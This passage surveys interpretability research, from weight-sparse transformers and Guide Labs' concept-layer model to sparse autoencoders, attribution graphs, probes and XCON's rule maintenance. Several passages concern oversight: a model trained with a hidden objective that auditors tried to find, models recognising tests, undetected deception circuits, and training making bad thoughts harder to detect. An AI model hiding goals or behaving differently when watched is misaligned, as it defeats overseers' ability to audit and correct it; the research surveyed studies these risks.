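A weight that has a clear role in closing strings might do something unrelated in other kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight has one short description that holds across all kinds of text.

Researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a possible rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

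To score a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it didn't:

score = the smaller of (recovery where it applies) and (1 − recovery where it doesn't)

Suppose zeroing the weight adds 100 units of error. If restoring it where the function applies removes 90 of them, and restoring it everywhere else removes 5, the score is 0.90, the smaller of 0.90 and 0.95 (1 − 0.05). The pass mark was 0.75. A function could apply to at most half of the text, so one that picked places at random would score no more than about 0.5.

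The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. A pass is "robust" if the function's average score on ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

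The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The sparse one had more than six times as many robustly explained weights as the other. Most of the ordinary models' apparent successes disappeared on new text.

The paper's abstract instead says that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. This range doesn't match any column of the results, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't explain where it comes from. The robust rates of 9.6% and 15.0% are safer to use because the paper defines them clearly and they come from the strictest test. The looser pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the sparse models always scored higher.

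The researchers also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but that count includes the zeros. In a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the remaining weights raises the total only from 99% to 99.15%. The 85% of nonzero weights without a robust explanation are the ones that matter for reading the model.

Some of those weights may still have simple roles that the test could not capture. The functions could use nearby fragments but could not express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current fragment, and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight. But even a perfect function predicts only when a weight matters. A reader could know that a weight matters at the word "import" without knowing what it does there.

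### A language model with a layer of concepts

Guide Labs, by contrast, makes only one layer readable. Its design adapts the concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. In their medical example, a network first predicted named findings, such as bone spurs, from a knee X-ray. A second step used only those predictions to grade the patient's arthritis. A doctor who disagreed with a finding could correct it and see how the grade changed.

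A language model would need names for many more things. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs produced these names for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. An existing language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

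Steerling fills in hidden words in blocks, instead of always writing the next word. For each word, the main network produces a list of numbers, as in other language models. The concept layer splits that list into three parts, so the score for any possible word is

score = named concepts + unnamed features + leftover

Each named concept contributes its activation, between 0 and 1, times a number for how strongly the concept favours that word. The unnamed features work the same way, but training determines what they stand for. There are about 101,000 of them, three times as many as the named concepts. The leftover is whatever the other two parts don't capture.

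Suppose the word is "goal", and the concept "football" has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 3 for that word. Football then contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the word's score. If other named concepts add 0.1, unnamed features add 1.4 and the leftover adds 0.3, the total is 4.5. Setting football's activation to zero while holding the rest fixed would lower the score to exactly 1.8.

### What the exact breakdown leaves out

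This arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the last step and doesn't show why the network gave football an activation of 0.9. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and most of the others are in the network beneath it, which is no more readable than an ordinary one. Steerling is like a pneumonia score that relies on a neural network to read the X-rays. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model.

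Exactness is also easy to achieve, because the leftover is defined as whatever the concepts miss. The three parts would add up correctly even if the concepts were meaningless. The researchers warn that a large leftover would make the breakdown "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", so they train the model to keep the leftover small.

By their measure, concepts and features account for 87.6% of the size of Steerling's average prediction, and the leftover accounts for the rest. That figure combines named concepts with unnamed features, so it doesn't show how much of Steerling's output a person could explain in words. For example, a prediction that gets 7 points from concepts and features and 1 from the leftover scores 87.5%, whether named concepts contribute 6 of those 7 points or only 1.

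Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each input word mattered by comparing it with the hidden-word marker that the model saw throughout training. The other retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues point out that this resemblance doesn't show that the passages caused the output.

### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs tested its concept names on people in two stages. For each concept, the researchers listed words that were much more common in passages labelled with it than in text generally. Nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts without the names and suggested their own. They judged 55% of the lists they saw to be a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent.

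Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. Guide Labs' automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The automatic names therefore seem at least as good as human ones when the word list makes sense.

The study tested only the library of concepts. The word lists came from labelled text, and participants never tried to predict or explain anything Steerling wrote. This leaves open whether readable concepts would help people notice the language model's mistakes. In the apartment experiments, people could read every weight and still missed the model's mistakes.

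Guide Labs had a language model rate how well the names of a sample of Steerling's concepts matched the words each concept favours most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The researchers also tried steering Steerling by adding a concept's numbers to the model's activity. On a version from late in pretraining, steering brought out the chosen concept slightly more than asking for it in the prompt did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts, generally less common ones, never became active, however strong the steering. The researchers attributed this to the lack of steering during pretraining and added some to the next phase.

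### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept can make the right words more likely and still carry information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this leakage, and it can happen because an activation is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose a model gives "sports" an activation of 0.85 in passages about women's teams and 0.80 in passages about men's. Both values mean "this is about sports", but a later step can use the difference to choose between "she" and "he". The breakdown would then correctly show that the sports concept affected the choice of pronoun, but readers couldn't tell why.

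Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept layers carry information beyond the concepts they are trained to represent, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent this. One remedy is to train the concepts separately, so that the final task can't influence them. But a unit trained only to recognise a handwritten 4 will probably give a 9 a higher score than a 0, because a 9 looks more like a 4. A later step could use that score to tell 9s from 0s.

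Marton Havasi and colleagues replied in 2022 that leakage is partly caused by having too few concepts. If the named concepts leave out something useful, training can encode it in their scores. They used strict yes-or-no concepts and added a separate channel for the missing information. Their models predicted about as well as leaky ones, and correcting a concept by hand worked much better.

Steerling's unnamed features are a channel of this kind, and Guide Labs added other safeguards. At first, training always replaced the predicted concepts with the correct labels, so the later steps couldn't use information hidden in the predictions. By the end of pretraining, the labels replaced the predictions only half the time, and Guide Labs reduced that share further in the next phase. A penalty also discourages overlap between the information in the named concepts and the unnamed features, but this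 overlap rose sharply in the last third of pretraining.

The labels leave some room for leakage too, because they apply to whole passages and not to single words. The model combines its activations for a concept across a passage as

probability that the concept appears = 1 − product of (1 − activation at each word)

For a passage of 100 hidden words, an activation of 0.03 at every word gives 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. An activation of 0.95 at one word and zero elsewhere also gives 95%. Both patterns fit the label equally well, so training can vary the activations from word to word for other purposes.

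None of Guide Labs' four main measures tests directly for leakage within a named concept. An outside researcher could test for it by taking passages that are equally about sports and checking whether the sports activation predicts something else, such as the gender of the players. If it does, the name "sports" doesn't fully describe the information in that activation.

### How much ability does the concept layer cost?

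Guide Labs claims that the concept layer reduces a model's performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of scale. To test this, it trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. One kind writes one word at a time, as most chatbots do, and the other works like Steerling.

The researchers estimated how quickly the error of each kind of model falls as computing increases. In the next-word models, the error was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. A thousandfold increase in computing therefore cuts the error by about 34% without the layer and 38% with it, so the models with the layer were, if anything, catching up.

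The comparison probably makes the concept layer's improvement with model size look steeper than it is, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The library has the same number of concepts whatever the size of the model, so the layer puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model whose main network has 10 million. The estimates also become implausible when extended to unlimited computing and data, where the error of next-word models would fall to 1.19 with the concept layer and only to 1.86 without it. The uncertainty range for the lower figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59.

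These results are good evidence that the reduction in performance from adding a concept layer doesn't grow quickly over the range tested, but they can't establish how large it is for a leading model. The researchers used smaller models to predict Steerling's own error fairly well (they predicted 2.61, and the actual figure was 2.72). This shows that models with a concept layer improve predictably, but it doesn't show that they match models without one.

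Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. Because the models differed in both computing and design, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. It is also a poor measure of absolute ability. At the end of pretraining, Steerling scored 29.8% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. It solved 4.9% of the programming problems in HumanEval.

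The researchers blamed a training schedule that hid too many words and a shortage of mathematics and code in the data. A short trial with better settings raised the MMLU score to 41.6% and the programming score to 5.5%. They then trained the model for fifteen times as long on a similar mix. General knowledge recovered quickly, which supports their view that the concept layer was not the main cause of that weakness.

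Guide Labs also tested a stricter design in models of about 1 billion parameters. It removed the leftover, so that every prediction had to pass through the named concepts and unnamed features. These models lost enough ability that the company kept the leftover in Steerling. The small loss of ability it reports for Steerling is therefore for a design in which three-quarters of the features have no names and part of each prediction can bypass all the features.

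## How much of an ordinary large network can be read after training?

Steerling's concept layer sits on top of a main network that nobody designed to be readable, and most language models in use have no part designed to be readable. Researchers who want to know what the parts of such a model mean have to work it out after training. They can now find recognisable concepts inside large models and change a model's answers by changing those concepts. They can explain some answers step by step, but nobody has explained a whole language model.

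### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

A single unit in a language model is often active for several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, calls such a unit polysemantic if changing its activity also affects how the model handles more than one of those concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, the crowding of many concepts into fewer units. Suppose a network has two units and has to keep track of three concepts. It could give each one its own pattern of activity:

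football = (1, 0)

French = (0, 1)

recipes = (0.6, 0.8)

The first unit is active for football and for recipes, and the second for French and for recipes, so neither has a single meaning. The network can also confuse concepts, because a report on a French football match, with football at 0.6 and French at 0.8, produces the same activity as a recipe.

Such accidents are rarer in large networks. The overlap between two patterns (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.6 for football and recipes, but typically about 0.016 for two random patterns across 4,000 units. A layer of that size can therefore hold far more than 4,000 nearly separate patterns, as long as only a few are active at once.

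Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which single units came to represent more than one feature, even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the three concepts from the two units. It first turns the activity h into a longer list of feature values z, most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds the activity by adding up one pattern d for each feature:

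z = ReLU(W·h + b)

rebuilt activity = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts W, b and the patterns to minimise

(squared distance between h and the rebuilt activity) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term favors an accurate copy, and the second penalizes every feature in use. Designers also fix the length of each pattern. Otherwise, training could halve the feature values and double the patterns' lengths, which would reduce the penalty without making the explanation simpler.

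Suppose the activity is (0.6, 0.8), λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder has already found the three patterns. Using recipes at a value of 1 copies the activity perfectly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Using football at 0.6 and French at 0.8 also copies it perfectly, but the penalty is 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. Training therefore favours recipes, which is correct for a recipe but not for the French football report. The penalty also makes feature values too small. With recipes at 0.95, the loss is 0.05² + 0.095 = 0.0975, slightly less than the 0.10 at the correct value of 1. Some newer versions avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest features.

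The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This experiment is much better evidence than the label alone because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

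Barez and colleagues list several ways in which these autoencoders fail:

- Some features are dead, meaning that they almost never become active. In a badly tuned autoencoder, they can make up 10% to 50% of the total.
- Several features can duplicate one another.
- A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S might stay silent on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over that case. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss the word.
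- A feature can split when the autoencoder gets larger. A feature for "bank" might divide usefully into investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into several features for the word itself.
- Training again with a different random start can produce different features. Often fewer than half stay the same, and the rare ones vary most.

The last problem makes it hard to treat the list as an inventory of the model. Two teams could study the same model with the same data and method and get different lists. Barez and colleagues advise treating the features as one valid approximate breakdown of the model's activity, since other breakdowns may reproduce that activity equally well.

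### Tracing an answer through a replacement model

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), introduced attribution graphs, which draw those connections.

In a transformer, attention steps alternate with blocks of hidden units called multi-layer perceptrons. The researchers trained a substitute for the perceptrons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a perceptron's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder copies the activity at one point in a network. The transcoder uses a small number of active features, each of which can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

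The substitute is only roughly right. According to Barez and colleagues, when it replaced every perceptron in an 18-layer model, its first choice for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore make corrections for that one prompt:

1. They run the original model and record where its attention went and how it rescaled its activity.
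2. They hold both of these fixed in the replacement.
3. At each layer they add an error term, which supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong.

The corrected replacement reproduces the original's activity exactly. With attention and scaling fixed, features affect one another only through multiplication and addition, up to each feature's threshold for becoming active, so every link has a definite size:

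link = activity of the source feature × strength of its connection to the target

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. With invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.75 contributes 1.5 to a "Texas" feature. A later feature that makes the word "Austin" more likely receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.6 from a feature for naming capitals, 0.2 directly from "Dallas" and 0.5 from error terms. The total is 2.5, of which the error terms' fifth is unexplained. The sum is exact only because the error terms, like Steerling's leftover, include whatever the features don't account for. Researchers then remove the weak links and group similar features by hand, since a full graph is too large to follow.

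### What Anthropic found, and how often

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with about 30 million features. Their graph for the Dallas question showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model output "Sacramento".

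They also found that the model planned its rhymes. Before it wrote the second line of a couplet, features for "rabbit", the word that would end the line, were already active. When they suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. Asked how it had done the addition, the model incorrectly described carrying the one, as taught in schools, which did not match the computation shown in the graph.

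These results are impressive, but they come from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, reports that researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended the work.

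Besides the error terms, the graphs leave out why the model attended to one word and not another. Attention is fixed in advance, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer sometimes depends on one feature having switched another off. Each graph covers a single prompt and usually a single output word, so it doesn't explain how a model writes a paragraph or how it would answer a different question.

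Researchers have begun to close some of these gaps. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use features to explain where attention goes and add these explanations to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, identifies the signals that cause attention without using a replacement model.

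### The size of the replacement

It is natural to think of the replacement as a simplified model, but it is much larger than the original. Barez and colleagues give its number of parameters as

(e × d² / 2) × (L² + 3L)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values passed between layers and e is the number of features per value. An ordinary transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so the replacement has roughly e(L + 3)/24 times as many as the layers it helps to explain. With e at 32, that is 28 times as many for 18 layers and 111 times as many for 80. Training a set for a model with 9 billion parameters took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips.

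The method therefore makes a network easier to read by giving it many more parts, most of which are inactive at any moment. A person reads only the few that matter for one answer. This is like following one path through a decision tree with a million leaves, except that the path through a tree is a complete account of how the tree reached its answer.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate network. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros,

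W ≈ A × B

so that each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit with few connections. For a replacement of equal accuracy, this took less than 1% of the data that a transcoder needed, and the resulting circuits had fewer connections. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, but there they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all 48 matrices only in GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller model, and had to adjust the remaining numbers with further training. The main tests measure how many parts a circuit needs, which is not the same as whether a person can say what each part does.

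### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can be convincing yet almost independent of the network it is meant to explain. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this with saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. If a map shows why the network recognised a bird, it should change once the network can no longer recognise birds, but some maps barely changed.

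Some maps changed, including those based on plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the upper layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and found that some methods still produced similar maps. The maps looked persuasive because they traced the object's outline, but a simple edge detector does that without any training.

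Alexander Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and strongly active parts of those lower layers will probably still affect the output strongly, so even a good explanation should partly resemble the original. They also showed that an uninformative map can easily pass the test. The test can still catch a method that ignores most of the weights, but passing it doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

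Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in 2025. They trained autoencoders on the activity of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with either trained or randomised weights. A language model then named the features, and the researchers tested how well the names predicted where each feature would be active. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

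An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "goal" in a network with random layers because the text itself has structure. Every occurrence of "goal" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers scramble that list without erasing it. A language model can then name the feature correctly, even though the network hasn't learned anything about goals.

The trained and random networks did differ, however. The trained networks' features were more abstract, while the random networks' features were more often tied to particular words. Interventions also distinguish the two, because a random network does not encode the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, so changing its features could not sensibly produce the answer Sacramento. Heap and colleagues concluded that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommended routine comparisons with random networks. Their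 result undermines claims based only on well-named features, but not claims also supported by successful interventions.

### Comparing features with simple probes

If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their features should be good at detecting those concepts. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, reported testing this on the task of recognising harmful intent in messages to a chatbot, including kinds of messages absent from the training examples.

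The competing method was a linear probe, a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's internal activity. Probes trained on the full activity were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar messages. The best single feature from an autoencoder did much worse. Combining about 20 features fit the training examples but still worked less well on unfamiliar messages. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

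There are two likely reasons for the difference. Harmful intent may be spread over many features rather than captured by one. An autoencoder also copies the network's activations imperfectly, and a detector given only the features can't use what the copy leaves out. The team lowered the priority of research on autoencoders, though it did not call them useless. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year, after finding that adding autoencoder features to ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement across 113 datasets.

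The best argument for autoencoders is that they serve a different purpose from probes. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has thought to look for. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that people should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones. DeepMind's team also found autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing flaws in datasets, much as the pneumonia model's graphs revealed missing heart rates.

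A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues gives this reply some support. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included autoencoders, but they could also search the model's training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. The experiment shows that access to more than a model's answers can help, but it doesn't show how much the features contributed.

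A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Showing that the network uses the information takes an intervention, as it does for features.

### Reading activity in words

Other methods skip the features and translate a network's activity directly into words. The *logit lens*, introduced in 2020, applies a model's final step to the activity partway through, as if the computation had stopped there. In one of the survey's examples, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The next item, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer. The method shows what someone could recover from the activity at each layer, but a word that appears there may have no effect on the model's answer.

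*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability research website, claims that some of a model's activity is already in a form the model can report. Its central term comes from psychology, where a global workspace is a shared store of information that many separate mental processes can use. If language models have something similar, researchers could learn a good deal about a model's reasoning from what it can report. They would still need other methods for the rest, such as the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition but described incorrectly.

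The survey by Barez and colleagues finds mixed evidence on whether models have special access to their own workings. When researchers insert the pattern for a concept into a model's activity, the model can sometimes report the concept. But Song and colleagues found that models predicted the randomness of their own word choices no better than that of other models. Li and colleagues showed that a system can pass standard tests of translating a model's activity into words without access to that activity.

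### How to judge an explanation

Because so many methods are in use, Barez and colleagues propose judging any explanation on five dimensions. The table's last column applies each dimension to the claim that Claude reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas".

| Dimension | Question | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the stated effects match what interventions do? | Switch off "Texas" and compare the result with the size of the link |
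| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Count how many questions about capitals depend on this path |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Reword the question, or retrain the transcoder |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove the path, then everything else, and check unrelated questions |
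| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask people to predict new answers with and without the graph |

Three scores measure a circuit's causal validity. Suppose a model's average lead for the right answer over a wrong one is 10 points. If removing the circuit cuts the lead by 6 points, to 4, its necessity is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 7 points, its sufficiency is 7/10 = 0.7. If removing the circuit also shifts the scores on unrelated tasks by a total of 2 points, its specificity is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. A low necessity score can mislead, because other parts of the network sometimes take over a removed circuit's function.

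According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They warn that a good copy of a network's activity may come from a different calculation, and that a circuit that is sufficient on test examples may miss backup routes and unusual cases. The risk of missing these grows when several circuits can produce the same behaviour, as they did in the tiny XOR networks. Barez and colleagues also warn that a feature with a clear meaning may not affect anything later in the network.

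They conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. This matters most when someone wants to show that something is absent. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%, so the researchers should report only that they found none in the part they examined. Even the 30% figure assumes too much, because nobody knows how to measure what share of a large model's computation an explanation covers. If the researchers study a replacement model, the original could also contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks.

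Researchers disagree about how much this incompleteness matters. The camp that Barez and colleagues call ambitious thinks that only a nearly complete understanding could rule out hidden dangers. The pragmatic camp wants methods that help with specific problems now, whether or not they explain the whole mechanism. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model could often tell that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed the activity associated with that awareness to see how the model behaved without it. This did not require knowing how the model recognised a test.

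Researchers who take the pragmatic approach have to show that looking inside a model works better than watching what it does. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would respond to altered situations. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those with only transcripts of its behaviour.

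### Five grades of "interpretable"

People who call a large network interpretable may mean any of five things, and most of the disagreement above comes from treating evidence for one kind of interpretability as evidence for another.

1. *Someone has found a feature.* Its activity goes with a concept that a person can name. Researchers have found millions of these in large models, but Heap and colleagues showed that random networks can pass the usual tests too.
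2. *The network uses the feature.* Changing it changes the output in the way its name suggests, as with the Golden Gate Bridge and the swap from Texas to California. Researchers have shown this for many features, though not for most of those they have named.
3. *Someone can trace how the network produced a particular answer.* Anthropic's researchers managed this to their own satisfaction for about a quarter of the prompts they tried in 2025, with parts of each calculation still unexplained.
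4. *The explanation predicts what the network will do with new inputs.* Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this fruitfulness and distinguish it from fitting the data that a researcher already had. The explanation of the bracket counter in OpenAI's sparse model reached this grade. For large language models, such successes are isolated.
5. *The explanation accounts for the whole network.* Nobody has done this for any language model.

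For ordinary large networks, the evidence is secure at the second grade for selected features and partial at the third. The fourth grade matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, and it doesn't strictly require the third. For example, DeepMind's probes recognised harmful intent in unfamiliar messages without explaining how the model represented it. But a probe predicts only what its labels describe, and an explanation of the mechanism might also help people anticipate failures that nobody thought to label.

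## Can inspectable models do the work of large networks?

If nobody can read a whole language model, one response is to build an equally capable system from parts people can read. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this is possible. The best evidence comes from companies and laboratories that spent decades writing very large rule systems by hand. A more modest plan is to train a large network and then have it produce something smaller that people or other programs can check, such as a decision tree, a program or a mathematical proof.

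### The dispute over "giant inscrutable matrices"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized neural networks in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that we have "no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices", the grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. In his view, diagrams of where a model directs its attention don't help determine whether it is planning to kill people.

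He doesn't think reading the matrices would be enough either. Developers who discovered that a moderately capable system had dangerous plans still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one without them. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, some of the apparent improvement will come from thoughts becoming harder to detect. He also expects a system like GPT-3 to think in concepts so alien that people couldn't follow its thoughts even if they could extract them from the numbers.

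In the LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied that a more readable alternative to large networks probably doesn't exist. Every generally intelligent animal has a brain made of a vast number of simple connected units, and neural networks took only a few years to outperform specialised software developed over decades for tasks such as translation. Among systems of this kind, those based on matrices are the easiest to study. Anyone with the file can read every number in them, whereas measuring the strength of one connection in living tissue takes a lot of work.

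1a3orn's most important claim is that models are hard to read because of their subject matter. To predict human writing as well as GPT-4 does, a model has to represent whatever people write about, which is nearly everything. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model with that ability will be very hard to read at first, whatever it is built from.

One commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* agreed that there was no easily readable alternative but thought that the structure of networks adds its own difficulties, such as superposition. Another imagined programmers writing ChatGPT by hand in Python, with a chess engine, a rhyme checker and a long list of facts. If someone edited the list to say that penguins live in Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada.

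OpenAI's weight-sparse models support the first commenter's view, because their circuits were much smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted Python code equally well. Two models of the same subject can therefore be equally capable but differ in how easy they are to read, so 1a3orn's claim is too strong. However, the sparse models were tiny, and making them readable took far more computing.

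*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that making a network inspectable limits how many concepts it can represent. If every direction in a network's activity had to stand for a single concept, the number of concepts would grow only in proportion to the number of units, whereas with overlapping patterns it can grow exponentially. The argument assumes that large language models rely on such overlap, and Yang does not test it experimentally.

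### XCON, a program made of readable rules

No one has built a system like ChatGPT by hand, but in the 1980s many companies built *expert systems*, programs made of if-then rules that captured what specialists knew. The rules were written by people rather than learned from data, so expert systems are not small inspectable models in the sense used so far. They still show whether a program made of readable rules is readable as a whole.

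*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes one of the most successful expert systems, later known as XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to configure its VAX computers. XCON took a customer's order, added any missing components and drew diagrams showing technicians where everything should go. A typical order contained about 90 components. The program had 772 rules. Roughly paraphrased, one rule assigns a dual-port disk drive to two controllers if the current task is assigning devices, the drive has no controller, and two suitable controllers are free.

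A hardware expert could read that rule and say whether it was right. When XCON made a mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible, asked an expert what was wrong with its conditions, and changed it or split it in two. In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, XCON configured all 50 orders correctly. Engineers can rarely repair a neural network this way, because a mistake seldom comes from one identifiable weight.

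It was much harder to predict what the whole program would do. An average order took 1,056 rule applications, and each rule could lead to about three others. With three options at each step, there are about 10³⁸¹ possible paths of 800 steps. XCON seldom had to search among them, because the details of the order usually determined the next step. But a reader would have had to follow every step to predict the result. In Lipton's terms, XCON was largely decomposable but not simulatable.

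### Why XCON became hard to maintain

XCON also kept growing. Polit, who worked at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that it had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later and 2,500 by 1984. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

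The trouble came partly from how the rules interacted. At each step, XCON found every rule whose conditions held and carried out one of them, so a new rule could change when the old ones took effect. Suppose rule A connects any disk drive to any free controller, while rule B connects a dual-port drive to two controllers. Both apply to a dual-port drive, and a program of this type might choose B because it has more conditions. If someone then adds rule C, with still more conditions, for dual-port drives in small cabinets, the program no longer uses B for those drives, although nobody has edited B.

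With 772 rules, about 298,000 pairs might interact in this way, and with 6,200 rules, about 19 million might. Most pairs never affect each other, but a maintainer has to know which ones do.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare". They say this is because the purpose of a rule in a large system is usually unclear. In the disk-drive rule, for example, one condition concerns what the program is currently doing and the rest concern hardware. A reader can understand every word of such a rule without knowing why someone included a particular condition or what would happen without it.

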